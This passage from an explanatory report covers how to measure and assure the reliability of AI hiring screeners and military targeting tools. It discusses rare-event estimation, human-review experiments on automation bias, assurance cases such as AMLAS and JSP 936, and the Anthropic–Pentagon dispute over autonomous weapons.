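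Once the copy was ready, each estimate on GPT-2 took only 128 samples. For the rarest events, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. An event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million might get an estimate anywhere from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. This is impressive for so few samples, but an error that large could change a decision about a weapon.

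Reichherzer and colleagues studied a practical failure, writing insecure computer code. In their main example, a version of the model Qwen3-8B had to write a program that compared two secret codes without its running time revealing anything about them. Another program checked the answers automatically. The researchers measured the failure rate in altered versions of the model that failed often, then used those measurements to estimate the original model's rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 checked answers, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Measuring a rate that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

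A serious weakness of importance sampling is that the altered copy may fail in different ways from the original. If the original occasionally confuses two applicants with the same name, but the copy mostly invents missing certificates, testers may see hundreds of failures and still underestimate how often the original confuses applicants. Reichherzer and colleagues saw large errors of this kind in longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways.

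#### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with several moderately unlikely ones. If a failure requires five stages and one case in ten gets through each, the probability of failure is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Imagine a detector that marks a bus as a missile launcher if its score for "launcher" exceeds 0.5. Testers generate 1,000 simulated scenes with buses and keep the 100 with the highest scores. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, and vary the weather, angle and lighting of the copies in proportion to how often such conditions occur. They then keep the best 100 again. If only the 100 scenes kept in the fifth round score above 0.5, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000. This takes about 5,000 scenes, whereas Liu and colleagues estimate that direct sampling would need about a million samples to estimate a rate that low reliably.

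Liu and colleagues apply splitting while a language model is writing. They start many answers, pause them at set points and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy the answers that seem more likely to fail, drop some of the others, and adjust each answer's weight so that the total weight stays the same.

For example, 100 half-written answers start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look likely to become harmful. The researchers replace those two with 50 copies, which share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy weighs 0.0004. If five of the copies end in a harmful answer and no other answers do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 1 in 500. Every word comes from the original model, which avoids the main weakness of importance sampling. Poor grouping makes individual estimates vary more, but they are still correct on average.

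Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. They studied very small models and a simple event, in which the model chooses a particular next word. Some older methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for such events, which would be dangerously reassuring in a safety test.

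Splitting usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a rival method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Someone assessing a weapon might reasonably prefer the rival method, since an unnecessary delay is usually less harmful than an unexpected strike on civilians.

A related technique makes repeated small edits to an answer and tends to keep those that move it towards the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found none. Small edits may not reach a failure that looks very different from a normal answer.

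### What the newer methods cannot measure

All of these methods need a program that can recognise a failure, because nobody can read hundreds of answers to each of thousands of prompts. The program's errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, ten of them harmful, and the program flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers. It will flag about 100 harmless answers as well as the ten harmful ones, and direct counting will overstate the rate about elevenfold. If the program can't recognise some type of failure, the estimate for that type will be zero however many samples the testers take.

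A program can easily detect some hiring failures, such as a screener reporting a nurse's licence as missing when the test résumé contained one, but it can't determine whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. Similarly, a simulation can show that a detector mistook a bus for a launcher, because the simulation's designers put the bus there, but no program can determine with certainty from a real satellite image how people use a building.

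None of these studies tested a hiring screener or a targeting system. Most measured harmful text, single words or short pieces of code, usually with models much smaller than the best current ones. Importance sampling and splitting require access to the model's probabilities or internal workings, which a vendor has but an employer usually does not. An employer can still run the same résumé through a screener many times and apply extreme-value forecasting to the results, as long as it knows the right answers.

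The methods also measure only failures that come from the model, so they would not reveal an outdated entry in a target database. Staff have to check the entries to find those. If they check a random 3,000 entries in a database of 10,000 and find none out of date, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, so up to ten entries in the database could still be outdated.

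## Whether human review catches the errors

Workday says its customers keep full control of hiring, and Admiral Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Such assurances imply that a person who makes the final decision will catch the software's errors. An assessor should test that claim like any other claim about a system, and it is plausible only if the reviewer has five things.

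| The reviewer needs | How review fails without it |
|---|---|
| Time | A Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether a radar track was a missile |
| Independent information | A reviewer who saw only the outdated record for Minab had nothing to compare it with |
| Skill | A recruiter who knows little about nursing accepts the wrong certificate |
| Authority | An analyst notices a wrong target, but only a busy commander can remove it |
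| Willingness to disagree | A recruiter can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify a rejection in writing |

Four of the five may not be enough. For example, an extra hour does not help a reviewer who can only reread the same wrong record.

Reviewers can also trust software too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. The crew of the Vincennes, who gave too little weight to correct data from Aegis, came closer to algorithm aversion. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but make the software useless.

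### Biased recommendations in hiring

Most employers appear to have a person review applicants before rejecting them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. They ran an online experiment with 528 US adults to test whether such review removes racial bias.

In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five men's résumés, and had four minutes to choose three of the men to interview. Two of the applicants were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other people had rated the work histories of these four as about equally good. The fifth applicant had experience in a different occupation. The 16 jobs included low-paid ones such as housekeeper and well-paid ones such as construction manager.

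The first round had no recommendations. In the others, simulated AI recommended one applicant from each racial group, favoured one group moderately, or recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real language models. Participants who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to favour one group, and the table shows how often they favoured White applicants. The figures for participants are estimates from a statistical model.

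| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured White applicants | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
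| No White applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral AI. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were about as biased as its recommendations. When it recommended candidates from only one group, they followed it 85 to 91 per cent of the time, whichever group that was.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 45 per cent less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when it recommended no White applicants. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant mostly resisted extreme bias that matched common stereotypes, but not extreme bias that contradicted those stereotypes, and this may be because they found the familiar prejudice easier to notice. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

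Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers could reduce bias by including such tests in training. The evidence for this is weak. Taking the test first appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

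The experiment shows that reviewers can pass on a bias, but it does not measure how often they catch a recommendation to interview an unsuitable person. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the shortlist, and the AI never recommended the fifth applicant. Participants picked the fifth in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15 per cent. The researchers treated this choice as a sign of inattention and excluded those rounds, so the results describe the more careful decisions. The participants were paid volunteers, mostly with little or no hiring experience, and no real applicant lost a job.

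A recruiter might miss this kind of bias even with plenty of time. Two White names at the top of one shortlist could reflect merit, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many shortlists. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that rules requiring a person in the loop are not enough. The criticism is fair for this kind of bias, and an employer needs to check selection rates across all its vacancies as well as asking recruiters to review each shortlist.

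### Wrong advice about aircraft

People did better in a military experiment where they could check the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The members of the public came from nine countries, were all aged 25 or under, and had all attended university.

Participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After their first answer, they usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way.

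In the five easier tasks, participants could see every feature they needed. When the AI's advice on these tasks was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and the public 18.2 per cent. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they include tasks where the advice was right.) Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about as often for both. Reviewers should, like the cadets, give more weight to a well-tested adviser, provided the description of the testing is accurate.

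The evidence of distrust is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice, in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' tasks and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They conclude that both groups did this more often than they accepted bad advice. But the cadets' figure covers 516 tasks, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy task with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 tasks × 4 of the 9 conditions). It therefore seems to include cases where the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would be counted as rejecting good advice, so the true rate of distrust is probably much lower.

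The groups also differed in skill. In untimed practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is close to chance, so the public had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. This does not prove that military training caused it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

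The experiment is also weak evidence of how tired officers would act in a war, because its subjects were cadets who classified ten pictures for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers could measure whether the cadets followed wrong advice, but not whether they overlooked a problem when the software raised no alert.

The two experiments may have produced such different results because they presented the advice differently. In the aircraft test, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and there was a right answer they could check. In the hiring test, they saw the recommendations alongside the résumés and had to choose among equally qualified candidates. An organisation could ask reviewers to record their own judgement first, at least for a sample of cases. This would take longer, and neither experiment directly tested whether the order makes a difference.

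Better software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review reporting that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

An organisation's rules can also cause over-reliance that no individual chose. Kahn and colleagues think this happened with Lavender. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and say early reports that officers had only seconds for each decision were probably wrong. If they are right, training individual officers to be more sceptical would not have solved the problem.

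### When the reviewer relies on the same record

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer with independent information catches 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 4.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 errors come from an outdated record that the reviewer also relies on. The reviewer catches none of those 15 and four of the other five, so 16 errors remain. The reviewer is as careful as before, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent.

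This is a common-cause failure, because one outdated record defeats both the software and the person checking it. The general formula for the number of errors left is:

errors × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Here s is the share of errors that come from the shared source, and m is the share of the other errors that the reviewer misses. In the example, this gives 20 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 16.

The table shows what different improvements would achieve, assuming that a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's.

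| Review process | Errors left out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who relies on the outdated record | 16 |
| The same reviewer, but catching every other error | 15 |
| Two reviewers who both rely on the outdated record | About 15 |
| A second reviewer with an independent source | About 3 |

Adding reviewers or having them take more care barely helps unless someone looks at different evidence. In hiring, for example, if the parser drops a nurse's licence number, the software's summary will omit it too. A recruiter who reads only the summary would have to open the original application to find the number.

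An assessor can trace each check back to its evidence to see whether the checks share a source. If the software, the analyst and the lawyer all rely on the same database entry for how a building is used, the organisation has checked that fact only once, even if several people signed the form.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Reviewers have more time for each case if the software decides only the easy ones. Usually, the software gives each answer a confidence score, and any case that scores below a set threshold goes to a person without a recommendation.

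Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program sorts 1,000 documents into those that show a valid forklift licence and those that do not:

| Stated confidence | Documents | Errors if the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 7 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 |

These scores are calibrated, which means that the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. If a person needs five minutes for each document and gets 5 per cent wrong, the employer has these options:

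| Threshold | Documents sent to people | Staff time | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 hours | 57 |
| 80% | 100 | 8 hours | 32 |
| 95% | 300 | 25 hours | 22 |
| People decide everything | 1,000 | 83 hours | 50 |

The 95 per cent threshold gives the fewest errors. Sending every document to people more than doubles the errors because, in this example, people are worse than the program at the easy documents. In practice, people would probably also make more mistakes on the documents that are hard for the program, so the assessor should measure their error rate on those.

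Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 per cent prevents ten errors and takes about 17 more hours of staff time. If the employer does not provide those hours, staff will hurry and the benefit may disappear. A surge in unusual cases makes this worse because the program refers more cases to staff when they are busiest.

The method depends on calibration, or how closely the program's confidence matches its accuracy. If the program were wrong on 70 of the 700 documents it marked 99 per cent confident, reviewers would see none of those errors at either threshold. They would also have missed most of the errors made by the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser. Assessors should therefore set the threshold using the accuracy they measure at each confidence level, and measure it again when the cases change.

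A model's confidence also reflects only the information it has. Software that reads "barracks" in a database can assign near-total confidence to that reading, even if the building is now a school. To catch this, designers need a separate rule that makes the software abstain when the evidence is too old or two sources disagree. Some language models abstain on nearly all pairs of equally qualified applicants, but that does not show they would abstain when a résumé contains a false date.

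### Testing people and software together

Separate tests of the software and the reviewers cannot show how well they work together. The assessor needs results for the software alone, people alone, and people using the software under the real procedure, all on the same cases. In an invented test with 500 cases, the results might be:

| Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 |
| Reviewers alone | 60 |
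| Reviewers with software | 45 |

The software and the reviewers together do better than either alone, but they could do much better. Suppose that, working alone, both were wrong on the same 20 cases, only the software was wrong on another 30, and only the reviewers were wrong on another 40. A team that always recognised which of them was right would make only 20 errors.

The assessor can then find out where the other 25 came from. If reviewers followed the software's wrong advice in 18 of the 30 cases and rejected its correct advice in 7 of the 40, automation bias is the larger problem. Encouraging reviewers to trust the software more would probably make the results worse.

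One group of reviewers should work with the software and a separate, similar group without it. If the same people answered alone and then saw the software's advice, having committed to an answer might make them more independent than they are in normal work. That design suits an organisation whose reviewers will also answer before seeing the advice.

#### Planting errors

Testers measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones. They need to include errors that are visible on the main screen, errors that only another available source would reveal, and errors that come from a record the reviewer normally trusts. A single average catch rate would hide differences between these types. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 80 per cent of ordinary errors but none of those from the outdated record.

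A test with more planted errors gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 per cent. If they catch 160 of 200, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent. These intervals assume independent results, so they are too narrow if a few reviewers account for most of the misses.

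Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people who find a mistake every few minutes will look harder for the next. If 2 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, a test with 20 planted errors needs about 1,000 recommendations. This makes realistic tests slow, but a short test full of obvious mistakes would probably overstate how well people review routine work.

Testers must also count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations, catches 16 of the 20 errors, and rejects 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones. Those 49 wrong rejections, which in hiring might be capable people who lose an interview, make up about three-quarters of everything the reviewer rejects.

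An employer can test its reviewers by planting invented applications in its normal queue, if it removes them before anyone is hired. An armed force should plant false targets only in exercises, since one that reviewers missed in a live system could lead to a real strike.

#### Working at a realistic speed

Tests should give reviewers the workload they will have in use, including interruptions and the end of a long shift. For targeting, testers could give similar groups 72 seconds per decision (the pace implied by Army leaders' hopes for Maven), five minutes and 20 minutes, and compare the share of errors each group catches. If that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent at the fastest pace, commanders will know that the extra speed triples the share of errors missed.

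If the logs show that reviewers opened a recent image and still approved the wrong target, those reviewers may need better training rather than more time. Testers should also track what happens after a reviewer objects, because a high catch rate prevents few errors if senior staff restore most of the rejected recommendations. At Minab, commanders reportedly approved targets despite repeated warnings about old information.

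### The duty to verify and promises of human control

The laws of war require more than a person's approval of an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states.

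"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military situation. A crew with one minute to respond to an apparent missile can check much less than staff planning an attack on a fixed building. If software cuts hours from that planning, it is harder to argue that nobody had time to look at a recent image. Reading the same outdated record twice is also weak verification, even when two officers do it.

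Employers have no equivalent duty to verify each rejection. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, with postponed rules that will require vendors to design high-risk systems, such as hiring software, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. A vendor could meet that design requirement even if an employer using its software gives recruiters ten seconds per application.

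Recent US and Chinese statements on human control are much vaguer than the duty to verify. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

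China's written account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

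Bessent's version also leaves the main questions open, because it does not define a "major" action or specify what an involved person must do. People approved the targets at Minab, so a rule requiring only human involvement would not have prevented that strike.

Earlier written statements from the US and Chinese governments were narrower. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024)). China's list of understandings from the September 2026 summit includes an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, but nothing on human control of weapons (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

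In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that the declaration's 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training for the people who use the systems.

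## Deciding that a system is fit for use, and withdrawing it

After the tests, an employer or armed force has to decide whether the results are good enough for the intended use. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries justify such decisions with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. When the argument concerns only safety, they call it a safety case.

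### How an assurance case works

An assurance case has three parts, which Richard and colleagues call claims, evidence and argument. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why the test results should hold in real use.

Suppose an employer claims that its screener rejects no more than 5 in 100 capable forklift drivers, and a trial found that it rejected 3 in 100. To support the claim with this result, the employer must explain why the applicants in the trial resemble next year's applicants. If the trial took place in summer, when many students apply, the result may be accurate and the claim still false. Richard and colleagues warn that an organisation with clear claims and good test results can appear to have assured a system when nobody has examined whether the results support the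 claims.

The main claim should cover only the operating conditions for which the organisation wants approval. The team then splits it into sub-claims small enough to test, and lists the doubts that could defeat each one. For example, if the software makes no errors on 3,000 test applications, that supports the sub-claim that it reads licence numbers correctly. But if all 3,000 were typed and some real applicants send photographs, the sub-claim may still be false. The team can test 500 photographs, restrict the claim to typed applications, or record the doubt as unresolved for the official who decides on approval.

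Small doubts also add up, as they do with knock-out rules. If each of ten independent sub-claims is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent.

### AMLAS and JSP 936

One established method for machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It combines a process for producing evidence with templates for the argument. The process has six stages:

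1. Scoping: describe what the model does in the wider system, and what the system needs from it.
2. Requirements: turn those needs into measurable limits on the model's errors.
3. Data: show that the training and test data suit the requirements.
4. Learning: justify the choice of model and how the developers trained it.
5. Verification: test the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Deployment: show that the model still meets its requirements inside the complete system.

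A team that fails at one stage goes back to an earlier one. If verification shows that a detector misses launchers in snow, the team may need more pictures taken in snow or a narrower claim about the conditions in which the detector works.

AMLAS covers the safety of the machine-learning part of a system, such as the object detector in a self-driving car. An employer could adapt it by treating a wrongful rejection as the harm to prevent. A team that used it on a target recogniser would still need a wider safety case covering the target database and the people who approve strikes.

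The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires this kind of evidence. It applies to every British defence project that includes AI, so unlike US Directive 3000.09, it covers decision support as well as weapons. Project teams must define the approved operating conditions, test the system throughout them, including at the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside them. The risks from AI go into the safety case for the wider system, and AI from a supplier must meet the same standard as AI that the ministry builds. "AI must not be adopted" where the difficulty of assuring a system creates too much risk.

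JSP 936 distinguishes between what teams "must" do and what they "should" do, and some important items are only recommendations. For example, teams "should" give evidence that their testing was sufficient, which is the link Richard and colleagues consider weakest, and an expert "should" make extra checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. The cover note describes the rule as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A British system in use may therefore have only a plan to comply fully.

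The ministry has since made some progress. By 2025 each of its major organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre that shows suppliers what evidence the ministry expects.

### Two short cases

The two cases below are invented, as are their numbers.

#### A résumé screener

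A firm wants to use a screener for forklift jobs, on applications in English and with a trained recruiter. The firm's main claim is that the screener rejects no more than 5 in every 100 applicants who could do the job. In a trial, the firm gives all 1,000 applicants a driving test, whatever score the screener gave them, and 400 pass.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The screener reads licences correctly | No errors in 3,000 test applications | Few of them were photographs |
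| The same applicant gets the same result | Rewording a résumé changed 1 per cent of results | The vendor may update the model |
| It rejects few capable people | It rejected 12 of the 400, with an upper confidence bound of 4.8 per cent | A driving test does not measure punctuality |
| It treats older applicants as well as younger ones | It rejected 6 of 60 capable applicants over 50, and 6 of 340 younger ones | The evidence contradicts the sub-claim |

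The screener's main weakness is that it wrongly rejected 10 per cent of older applicants, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 trials. The gap isn't visible in the overall figure because most applicants were younger.

The firm should approve the screener for a narrower use. The software may advance applicants but not reject them, and a recruiter reads every other application in its original form, without seeing the screener's score. If the screener also advanced 90 of the 600 people who failed the driving test, the recruiter would read 522 applications instead of 1,000. At 60 a day, that takes about nine days instead of 17. The firm can mix in some applications that the screener advanced, so that the recruiter does not treat them all as rejects.

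Meanwhile, the firm can look for the cause. If the parser can't read an older type of licence, the firm could fix it and run a new trial with more applicants over 50, which might justify full approval.

#### A target-recommendation tool

An armed force wants a tool that ranks fixed sites in a database and recommends which to strike. The main claim made for the tool is that at most 1 in 10,000 of the sites staff approve will be civilian. The software ranks sites correctly in simulations, and the data reach users' screens intact.

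The weakest part of the system is the database. Analysts check 2,000 random records against recent evidence and find that 100 are out of date. Ten of those, or 1 in 200 of all the records checked, describe sites that are now civilian. In an exercise, reviewers with recent images catch 90 per cent of such sites. They miss the rest, about 1 in 2,000 records, which is five times the limit. A better ranking algorithm would not lower that rate, because the errors are in the records.

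The armed force should refuse to approve the tool for fixed sites. A commander might object that staff without the tool rely on the same records, and JSP 936 lets a team argue that AI poses no greater risk than the process it replaces. That defence would be fair if the number of strikes stayed the same, but commanders usually want such a tool so that staff can plan more strikes.

A second check that used a different source and also caught 90 per cent of civilian sites would cut the rate to about 1 in 20,000, if the two checks failed independently. Such sources can be easy to find. Murals on the school at Minab were visible in Google Earth at least eight years before the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

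To meet the limit, the two checks together may miss no more than 2 per cent of civilian sites. Testers would have evidence that the checks achieve this if they planted about 150 civilian sites in exercises and staff approved none of them. They would need to plant more to allow for uncertainty in the estimate of 1 in 200.

### When the case becomes paperwork

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want approval, so they may collect evidence for a decision that someone has already made. The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod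 Review in 2009.

The Nimrod already had a safety case. It was finished in March 2005 after nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

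The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* shows how this assumption turned the work into a "tick-box" exercise. Even a perfect 30-year record would have been weak evidence, because under Littlewood and Strigini's formula such a record alone gives only an even chance of another 30 years without a disaster.

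Independent review is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, with advice from the defence company QinetiQ. Besides having a separate employer, a reviewer therefore needs the original test data, enough time, and the power to stop an approval.

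Reviewers also need a shared standard. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on workshops with industry and other interested groups, notes that different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on an assurance case. The participants found it hard to define objective criteria for that verdict. Auditors need expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of the case to protect trade secrets. An organisation can at least measure the disagreement by giving the same case to two teams working independently.

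A second remedy is to record the evidence against the system, because an official who reads only favourable results can't tell whether the team found no problems or left them out. The file should include failed tests, abandoned claims, and every doubt raised, with a note of who closed any of them and why. The organisation can also pay someone to write the strongest case for refusing approval.

Some current research examines the argument itself. Richard and colleagues point out that test results come from a particular version of the system, under particular conditions, on a sample of cases, using chosen measures. The argument is sound only if all four correspond to actual use. For the forklift screener, a reviewer would ask whether:

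- the vendor has changed the model since the trial
- the recruiter now works under more time pressure
- the applicants still resemble those in the trial
- a driving test is a good measure of the job.

An organisation could go further and plant flaws in an assurance case, such as a result from an old version of the software, and count how many its reviewers find. Richard and colleagues did not test whether closer scrutiny of arguments leads to better decisions. The approach is promising mainly because reviewers look for gaps that good test results can hide.

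### Who decides: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over who may judge an AI system unfit for a use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. This account, which neither side disputes, comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

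Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of reliability. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons may be critical for national defence, and that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had offered joint research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. In an earlier email to the Pentagon, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including how they fail.

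The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

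The two sides were arguing about different things, one about whether the use was lawful and the other about reliability, which depends on how often a system fails at a particular task. A weapon could be lawful and still fail more often than its maker thinks acceptable. Amodei's public statement gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't check his claim against a stated limit. His claim was also about the models of February 2026, and would need new tests as the models improve.

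Neither side had enough information for a complete assurance case. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude. But according to the court's order, the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version before military use, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had it. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in contracts, so the company could not have detected or blocked a forbidden use.

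The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

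Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two appeals judges at the May hearing treated Claude's unpredictability as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. Unpredictability is also a good reason to keep a model out of autonomous weapons, so it supported both sides' arguments. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons.

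The Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

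A developer should not have the final decision on military use, because it has commercial interests and sees little of the operation. But a commander who wants a tool quickly also has an incentive to overlook its faults, as did the people who assumed the Nimrod was safe. The developer should disclose the limits it knows of, and an independent test office should judge whether the evidence supports the proposed use. The government would still decide, but an official who overruled the testers would have to sign a written explanation. Cuts to the Pentagon's test office make this arrangement harder to carry out.

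### Keeping an approval true

A system that was rightly approved can later become unfit for use, even if no one makes a new decision about it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns US defence, divides the work into phases of preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, and the last phase continues for as long as the system is in use.

#### Monitoring and retesting

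JSP 936 requires users to monitor both the system's performance and the conditions in which it works. Monitoring conditions can give an earlier warning than monitoring performance alone. If the share of job applications sent as photographs rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the employer can test how well its screening system reads photographs before the system wrongly rejects many applicants.

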